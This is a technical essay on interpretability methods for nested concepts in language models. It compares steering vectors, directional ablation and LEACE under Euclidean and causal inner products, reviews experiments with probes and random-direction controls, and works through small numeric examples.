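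### Straight and curved paths

Wurgaft and colleagues use curved paths, which replace the dot product with a different geometry. They intervened at layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B's 32 layers, so the intervention could affect only the last few layers. For each pair of answers, such as Tuesday and Friday, they placed 50 points along the straight line between the two average activations and 50 along the fitted curve. They replaced the model's activation with each point in turn and averaged the resulting output distributions over 16 prompts.

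To score a path, they also fitted a curve to the output distributions that the model produces without intervention. They measured how far each steered distribution p was from the nearest point q on this curve using

−log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ),

where Σ here means a sum over the possible answers and a class for all other tokens. The measure is zero when the two distributions are identical.

They then reversed the experiment. They started from a path along the curve of natural outputs and searched for activations that would produce it. R² measures how closely the path they found follows the curve of natural activations, with 1 for a perfect match. The results were:

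| Task | Distance from natural outputs, curved path | Distance, straight path | R², path found by the search | R², straight path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

On average, the straight path led about 2.8 times as far from natural outputs as the curved one. Some of this advantage is expected, because the curve passes through the average activations for the answers in between, and the model should answer "Wednesday" near the average activation for Wednesday. The reverse experiment is more informative. It searched only for activations that produced the right outputs, and those it found were still near the curve, though less closely for ages.

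These experiments can't distinguish a Euclidean vector from a causal one. The shortest path between two points is a straight line under any fixed inner product, even though lengths and angles differ. The path between the average activations for plants and animals is therefore the same under the dot product and the causal inner product. The two inner products lead to different interventions when a researcher has to convert a direction in unembedding space into a steering vector.

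It is also unclear what a curved path between "plant" and "animal" should pass through, because no concept lies between them the way Wednesday lies between Tuesday and Thursday. An experiment in which Llama learned a 5 × 5 grid of arbitrary words from the prompt is a closer parallel to hierarchies. Moving an activation along one coordinate of the fitted surface changed the predicted position in one dimension of the grid and hardly affected the other. Adding a parent contrast should be similarly selective, but the two grid coordinates can vary independently, like gender and language, whereas "mammal" implies "animal".

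### Controls for a steering claim

A claim that a vector controls one level of a hierarchy and leaves another alone needs at least four controls:

- Matched vector length. A longer vector usually has a larger effect, so researchers should compare vectors at equal strength. Xenos and colleagues set the strength of CCS, the difference in means and two other additive methods as a fraction of each activation's length. Equal Euclidean length can still give unequal effects on the output, so for parent and child concepts it is better to adjust each vector until it changes the odds between the parents by the same amount.
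- Random directions. A vector unrelated to animals also leaves the average odds between mammals and reptiles almost unchanged. Researchers should compare the vector with random directions of matched strength, and with vectors estimated from shuffled words. Directions drawn with the covariance of real activations are a fairer comparison than directions drawn uniformly, because many uniform directions hardly occur in the model's activations.
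- Off-target concepts. The test should include siblings under both parents, unrelated categories such as vehicles, and separable concepts such as language and capitalisation. Researchers should report the absolute change in each text, because increases and decreases can average to zero.
- Fluency. A vector can leave the odds between mammals and reptiles unchanged while making the text unreadable. Over conversations of 20 turns with Qwen3-8B, the share of replies that both contained the concept and read fluently fell from 36% to 10% with the difference in means, and from 93% to 80% with CCS. A single next-word test would not have shown this decline.

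Twenty-three people also rated 296 responses as a check on Xenos and colleagues' automated scores, and they ranked the five methods in the same order as the language model judge. In the individual ratings, CCS expressed the concept more strongly than other methods but scored somewhat lower on fluency and relevance, a trade-off that the combined score hides.

### Separating a Euclidean from a causal vector

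The clearest comparison starts from the same word vectors. Let d be the mean unembedding vector of animal words minus that of plant words. A Euclidean method adds d itself to the context embedding, while a causal method adds Σ⁻¹d. Let c be the corresponding difference between reptiles and mammals. The average changes in log-odds are:

| Vector added | Animals over plants | Reptiles over mammals |
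|---|---|---|
| d | d·d | d·c |
| Σ⁻¹d | dᵀΣ⁻¹d | dᵀΣ⁻¹c |

Suppose the vocabulary's variance is 4 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second, with no covariance, and let d = (4, 1) and c = (1, −1). Adding the causal vector, (1, 1), raises the log-odds of animals over plants by 5 and leaves the log-odds of reptiles over mammals unchanged. Adding the Euclidean vector, scaled to have the same effect on the parents, raises the log-odds of reptiles over mammals by 0.88, multiplying their odds by 2.4. If c were (1, −4) instead, the Euclidean vector would leave the log-odds of reptiles over mammals unchanged, and the causal vector would lower them by 3. Either method could therefore be more selective, depending on the model's vectors.

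Whitening changes only the scale of LDA's readouts when LDA is used without shrinkage, so the difference in means is a better choice for this comparison. For the same reason, Park and colleagues' table would not show much about the inner product even if it included an unwhitened LDA vector.

At the output layer, the result would favour the causal inner product if Σ⁻¹d changed the odds between children less than d did, across many parents and on words not used to compute the vectors. That result would still describe only the unembedding matrix. Adding each vector separately at an earlier layer and running the rest of the model would test whether the difference between them matters for the model's computation. That test should include a difference in mean activations, since neither d nor Σ⁻¹d will necessarily steer well at that layer. Replacing Σ with a matrix that has the same eigenvalues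 but random eigenvectors, the control from *Concepts Whisper*, would show whether any advantage comes from the particular directions that Σ⁻¹ shrinks. If d and Σ⁻¹d changed the odds between children equally at matched strength, choosing between them would make no practical difference to this kind of selectivity at that layer.

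## Removing a parent or child direction

Directional ablation tests whether a model relies on a concept's vector by removing the activation's component along that vector and checking what the model loses. Adding the "animal" vector can make a model write about animals even if the model doesn't rely on that vector when it reads an ordinary text about a dog. For nested concepts, the result of ablation depends on whether a researcher removes the child's whole vector or only its innovation, and on the inner product used to measure the component.

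### The two ablation formulas

Let x be an activation and v a concept vector. Euclidean ablation replaces x by

x − v(v·x)/(v·v),

which has a dot product of zero with v. For an inner product with matrix M, the counterpart is

x − v(v·Mx)/(v·Mv),

which has an inner product of zero with v under M. The causal version for context embeddings uses M = Σ, the covariance of the unembedding vectors, rather than Σ⁻¹.

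Both formulas subtract a multiple of the same vector v, and the inner product's matrix M only affects the multiple. At the output layer, ablation is therefore steering with a strength that depends on the text and on M. If k is the fraction in the formula, the log-odds of token y₁ over token y₀ change by −k v·(γ(y₁) − γ(y₀)). If v favours all animals equally, neither formula changes the odds of "dog" over "cat".

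### Removing "dog" from a text about cats

Consider the vectors animal = (2, 0), dog = (2, 1) and cat = (2, −1) under the dot product. A text about cats has the activation (2, −1), and its readout on "animal" is 4. Removing the whole "dog" vector gives

(2, −1) − (2, 1)·3/5 = (0.8, −1.6),

which lowers the "animal" readout to 1.6. The text doesn't mention dogs, but it loses 60% of its "animal" readout because the "dog" vector contains the "animal" vector. Removing only the innovation of "dog", (0, 1), leaves the readout at 4:

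| Vector removed | Dog activation | Its "animal" readout | Cat activation | Its "animal" readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | 4 | (2, −1) | 4 |
| "Dog" | (0, 0) | 0 | (0.8, −1.6) | 1.6 |
| Innovation of "dog" | (2, 0) | 4 | (2, 0) | 4 |
| "Animal" | (0, 1) | 0 | (0, −1) | 0 |

Removing the innovation also makes dogs and cats identical, because they are the only two siblings and their innovations lie on one line. With four symmetric siblings, the innovations have a pairwise cosine of −1/3, so removing one takes away only a ninth of another's squared length.

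Removing a child's vector from an activation lowers the parent readout by a share equal to the squared cosine between parent and child, provided the activation contains the full parent vector and nothing else in it overlaps with the child's vector. At the average cosine of 0.72 that Shang and colleagues measured in whitened coordinates, the loss would be about half. If a model stops treating cats as animals after a researcher removes "dog", the likely reason is that this also removed much of "animal".

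### Removing "animal" under two inner products

Now take context embeddings with

M = Σ = [[4, 2], [2, 2]],

the parent vector p = (1, 0) and the innovation (1, −2). Multiplying p by Σ gives (4, 2), whose dot product with the innovation is 0, so parent and innovation are orthogonal under the causal inner product. Their ordinary cosine is 0.45. The vector for "dog" is the parent plus the innovation, (2, −2). The vector for "cat" is the parent minus the innovation, (0, 2). Both have a causal readout of 4 on "animal".

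Causal ablation of p subtracts (1, 0) from each activation. This leaves (1, −2) for dog and (−1, 2) for cat, and both "animal" readouts fall to 0. Euclidean ablation sets the first coordinate to zero, which subtracts (2, 0) from the dog activation and nothing from the cat activation. The "animal" readouts become −4 for dog and 4 for cat.

These readouts are log-odds if (4, 2) is the difference between the unembedding vectors of an animal word and another word. Before ablation, the animal word is 55 times as likely as the other word in both texts. Causal ablation makes the two words equally likely in both. After Euclidean ablation, the animal word is still 55 times as likely in the cat text, but the other word is 55 times as likely in the dog text. The average log-odds are zero after either method, so averages alone would not reveal this difference.

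Both methods preserve the contrast between dog and cat. The readout for this contrast has weights (0, −2), which give 4 for "dog" and −4 for "cat". These weights have a dot product of zero with p, so subtracting any multiple of p leaves the readout unchanged. An intact contrast between children therefore doesn't favor one inner product over the other, and the test has to compare how much of the parent each child loses.

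### LEACE: removing everything a linear probe can read

LEACE, a method that Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, removes all linearly readable information about a concept. For a concept with two classes, such as texts with and without animals, it has the same form as ablation under a metric:

x − δ(δ·C⁻¹(x − μ))/(δ·C⁻¹δ),

where δ is the difference between the class means, C is the covariance of the activations and μ is their overall mean. The metric is thus M = C⁻¹, and the method measures each activation from the mean rather than from zero. At the last layer, C⁻¹ and Σ give the same ablation, apart from this centring, if C is proportional to Σ⁻¹.

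After this operation, both classes have the same mean. Every weighted sum of coordinates then has the same average in both classes, and a linear probe trained with a standard loss does no better than a constant guess. Euclidean ablation of δ also makes the class means equal, but LEACE does so with the smallest average squared change to the activations.

To see the difference, add two vehicle texts to the example, with bus = (1, −2) and train = (−1, 2). The class means of animals and vehicles differ by δ = (1, 0), which is also the parent vector p. The "animal" readouts change as follows:

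| Text | Before | Euclidean ablation | Causal ablation | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 4 | −4 | 0 | 2 |
| Cat | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Bus | 0 | −4 | 0 | 2 |
| Train | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Average squared change to the activation | | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

All three methods make the dog activation identical to the bus activation and the cat activation identical to the train activation, so no probe can tell animals from vehicles. But the later parts of the model still apply their old weights. After Euclidean ablation, those weights give trains the readout of an animal and give dogs and buses a readout that no text had before. In this example, LEACE and causal ablation use the same weights, (4, 2), because the vehicles vary along the same axis as the animals. In a real model, the two methods' weights generally differ.

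LEACE's guarantee requires removing δ. Researchers often remove a probe's weight vector instead, and it can point in a very different direction. If the cosine between the two is 0.30, the median reported earlier for probes in Llama 3.1 8B, Euclidean ablation of the weight vector would leave 95% of the distance between the class means.

### Depth and distance in a tree

A hierarchy also has properties that no single concept vector captures, such as an item's depth in the tree and the number of steps between two items. In *H-Probes*, Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained probes for both properties and then removed the subspace the probes found. Their trees contain numbered nodes rather than concepts, so a child node is not a kind of its parent in the way that a dog is a kind of animal.

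Each prompt showed a small binary tree with randomly numbered nodes and asked for the shortest path from one node to another, or through three nodes in turn. The main dataset had 1,000 such questions on trees one or two levels deep. The researchers tested three reasoning models, distilled from DeepSeek's R1 into Qwen models, and three Qwen chat models. The largest reasoning model, with 14 billion parameters, gave exactly the right path for 88.5% of questions, while no chat model exceeded 18%.

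The researchers recorded the activations at the node numbers in each final answer and reduced them to their ten main principal components. They then trained two probes:

- The distance probe is a matrix B that maps the ten components to between two and five dimensions. Training makes ‖Bx − Bx′‖ match the number of steps between the nodes with activations x and x′.
- The depth probe is a weighted sum of the ten components that predicts how far a node is from the root.

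The squared distance in the first probe is (x − x′)ᵀBᵀB(x − x′), so the probe learns an inner product, BᵀB, that fits the tree.

In the 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, both probes beat versions trained on shuffled nodes, most clearly between layers 25 and 35. Probes trained on five separate parts of the data found similar subspaces. On trees three or four levels deep, the distance probe also worked well, but the correlation between predicted and true depth was only about 0.2 to 0.3. Both probes were more accurate when the model had answered correctly.

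A simpler possible explanation for the distance results is that the probe reads only token position. Along a shortest path, the number of steps between two nodes equals the number of places between them in the written answer, so such a probe would get every distance right for half of the questions. It would also transfer to deeper trees and do worse on wrong answers. Shuffling the nodes does not rule this out, because it also breaks the link with position. Pairs from paths that double back would be a better test, because two appearances of the same node are zero steps apart in the tree but several places apart in the answer.

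### Comparing the tree subspace with other subspaces

For the removal, Dawes and colleagues combined a five-dimensional distance subspace with the depth direction. With six orthogonal unit vectors as the columns of H, they replaced each activation x at layer 31 by

x − HHᵀx

throughout the generation of a new answer. This is Euclidean ablation of six directions at once, even though the distance probe had learned a different inner product. They tested only questions that the model had originally answered correctly, and compared the tree subspace with four others:

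| Subspace removed | Effect compared with removing the tree subspace |
|---|---|
| Random, six dimensions | The control that the researchers considered easiest to beat |
| Top six principal components of the reasoning text | Similar loss of accuracy, smaller change in logits |
| Top six principal components of the node activations | Somewhat greater loss of accuracy, larger change in logits |
| All dimensions | Accuracy of zero, but a smaller change in logits |

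In the most informative comparison, removing the top six principal components did more damage than removing the tree subspace, although those components were not chosen for any relation to the tree. The probes could use only the top ten components of the node activations, so the six-dimensional tree subspace lies within the ten directions along which those activations vary most. The results therefore show that the model depends on this high-variance region, but not that it depends on the tree directions in particular. Removing a random six-dimensional subspace within the same ten components would be a fairer control.

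In a further experiment that supports the same conclusion, the researchers kept 50 components instead of ten. The probes became more accurate, but removing their subspace changed the logits much less. They suggest that the larger subspace mixes relevant structure with noise. Another possibility is that the new probes relied on directions with less variance, so removing those directions changed the activations less.

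Dawes and colleagues also tested grade-school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset, using another language model to judge which reasoning steps depended on which. The 14-billion-parameter reasoning model lost 20 of its 364 correct answers (5.5%) when they removed the distance subspace, compared with 10 (2.7%) for a random subspace. Removing depth as well reduced the loss to 4.4%, so differences of this size may be noise. The chat model lost 34% of its correct answers without the distance subspace, compared with 6% for a random subspace, which is much stronger evidence that it used something in the distance subspace.

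In HiBench, a benchmark of hierarchical tasks, the researchers examined 82 questions about the common ancestor of two nodes. The reasoning model originally answered 33 correctly. Removing the tree subspace turned 16 right answers wrong and 16 wrong answers right, so the total stayed at 33. Removing a random subspace turned 9 right answers wrong and 11 wrong answers right. The tree subspace affected the answers, but the model reached the same accuracy without it. The main tree experiment could not have revealed this pattern because it included only questions the model had originally answered correctly, so it could record only losses.

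### A control with random directions

Most ablation experiments remove one direction for one concept. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) did this for 17 concepts, including plurality, negation and formality, in 29 models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Each concept had about 250 pairs of sentences, one with the concept and one without. The direction at each layer was the difference between the two classes' mean activations at the last token. The outcome was "separation" at the model's final layer, defined as the distance between the two class means divided by the typical spread within a class.

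Removing the concept direction reduced separation by 66.3% on average, while removing a random control direction at the same layer reduced it by 0.07%. In all 472 combinations of model and concept, removing the concept direction had a larger effect than removing any of the ten random directions. The loss of separation therefore depends on which direction is removed.

The ratio between the two percentages means little, as Henry points out. A random direction in d dimensions has an expected squared overlap of 1/d with any fixed direction, which is about 0.05% for 2,048 dimensions. The random result is therefore at chance level, and doubling the model's width roughly doubles the ratio. The 66.3% is also somewhat inflated, because the analysis left out 21 combinations in which removal did not reduce separation. Most of them came from GPT-2 and GPT-2 Medium, where removing the concept direction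 often increased separation for unknown reasons.

Concept directions change a great deal between layers, which affects how researchers should compare a parent with a child. Henry divided each model's depth into regions around the peaks of separation, and the directions at the start and end of a region had an average absolute cosine of only 0.285. Removing the layer 10 direction for "animal" may therefore leave most of the concept in place at layer 20.

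Layer depth also affects how much separation is lost. In 69.2% of comparisons, removing directions after a region had ended reduced final separation more than removing them at its peak. When the control layers were matched for depth and number, the later layers had the larger effect in only 53.3% of comparisons, which is consistent with chance. If a researcher removed "animal" at layer 12 and "dog" at layer 24, a larger effect for "dog" could come from the difference in depth alone.

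### Lost separation is not lost behaviour

Ablation reduces separation partly by construction. If δ is the difference between two class means, Euclidean ablation of δ changes that difference to δ − δ(δ·δ)/(δ·δ) = 0, so separation at that layer disappears whether or not the model uses the direction. In *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026), Henry acknowledges this circularity and concludes that only the effect that reaches the final layer is informative.

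Even in the final activations, the separation between classes can include differences that don't affect the output. Suppose the final activations of texts about animals and texts about places differ by (3, 0.5) on average, and the unembedding vectors of two relevant words differ by (0, 4). Removing the direction (1, 0) reduces the distance between the class means by 84%, from 3.04 to 0.5. The average log-odds of one word over the other still differ by 2 between the two kinds of text, because these log-odds don't depend on the first coordinate.

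*Geometric Evolution Maps* does not test behaviour. The companion paper cites a small behavioural test in which removing the directions had a specific effect on next-word predictions in 27 of 28 models. But removing a direction at the layer where separation peaks suppressed the concept no more than a matched control did. Henry therefore describes the evidence that these layers matter as geometric, "not yet behavioral".

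The same distinction applies to erasure methods. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, studied whether activations reveal that an answer to a factual question is correct. They used three methods, each for a different question:

| Method | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Does adding the direction change the model's answers? | The rate of false answers shifted by 9.1 percentage points in Qwen2-7B |
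| Concept erasure | Is the subspace necessary? | Detection fell to chance |
| Distributed alignment search, which swaps parts of activations between examples | How few dimensions carry the effect? | At most five |

The paper presents the erasure result as evidence that the subspace is necessary. The result shows that a probe needs the subspace to detect correct answers, but the model might still produce correct answers without it. To test this, a researcher has to erase the subspace during generation and score the new answers.

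### Repair by later layers

An ablation with no effect is weak evidence that a model doesn't use a direction, because later layers can restore what the ablation removed. If a researcher removes the "animal" direction from the activation at the last token, an attention head in a later layer can copy it back from the word "dog" earlier in the text.

Nested concepts allow another kind of repair, because the child implies the parent. Removing "animal" from the activations (2, 1) and (2, −1) leaves (0, 1) for dogs and (0, −1) for cats. Suppose that all other texts are at (0, 0). The average of dogs and cats is also (0, 0), so no linear probe can separate animals from the rest. A multilayer perceptron, which is not linear, can do it by adding the outputs of two hidden neurons:

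ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(−x₂),

where x₂ is the second coordinate. The result is 1 for dogs and cats and 0 for everything else. Adding (2, 0) times this result to the activation restores the original vectors exactly. Linear erasure of a parent therefore doesn't prevent the next layer from working out the parent from its children.

In the random-direction experiment, a third of the separation survived. This could reflect repair, but Henry did not measure repair directly. Henry took the direction from one layer and usually ablated it at the next. When the two layers differed, their directions had an average cosine of 0.828. At that cosine, 56% of the distance between the class means would remain immediately after the ablation, without any repair.

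Removing the direction at several layers, which should make repair harder, had mixed results. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing it at every selected layer usually reduced separation more than removing it at the best single layer, but this never happened in Pythia-6.9B or GPT-2 XL. One possible reason is that an early ablation changes the later activations, so a direction estimated from unmodified text no longer fits them.

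A poor estimate of the direction can also be mistaken for repair. In Gemma 2 2B, a probe detected the concepts as well after the ablation as before, with a score of 0.95 where 0.5 is chance. In GPT-2, the same procedure lowered the score from 0.995 to 0.64. But directions estimated from two halves of the Gemma data had a cosine similarity of only 0.76, compared with about 0.97 in seven other models. The probe could still detect the concepts in Gemma because the ablation had largely missed them, and Henry concludes that 250 pairs are too few for this model.

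### Damage from unnatural activations

Removing a direction can have a large effect even if the model didn't need the concept. Ablation can produce activations that no text would produce, and later layers may respond to them unpredictably. For example, if every ordinary activation has a value between 8 and 12 along some direction, setting that value to zero creates an activation unlike any the model has processed before. Subtracting only the deviation from the mean, as LEACE does, reduces this problem.

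Because of normalisation, removing one concept's direction also changes the values of other concepts. Suppose an activation is (3, 4), with one coordinate for each concept, and the model then divides it by its length to get (0.6, 0.8). If the first coordinate is removed beforehand, the activation is (0, 4), which normalises to (0, 1). The second concept's value rises by 25%, from 0.8 to 1, although the ablation did not touch it. This effect is stronger when the removed component is larger, which is another reason why high-variance directions make better controls than random ones.

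If removing a direction impairs performance on one task, leaves related tasks unaffected, and does more harm than removing an equally large component elsewhere, the model probably uses information along that direction for that task. The direction may still carry other information, such as a token's position in an answer. The result also doesn't show that the model represents the concept only along that direction.

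None of these experiments removed a parent and a child concept from the same activation. Places would suit such a test because a model can name both a city's country and its continent. A researcher could take the activation of "Osaka", remove the "Japan" innovation (what "Japan" adds to "Asia"), and ask the model which country and continent the city is in. If the model uses separate parent and innovation directions, it should fail to name the country but still name the continent. Removing the whole "Japan" vector should impair both answers, while removing the "Japan" innovation from the activation of "Seoul" should have little effect on either. Running the test with both ablation formulas would show whether the choice of inner product affects the answers.
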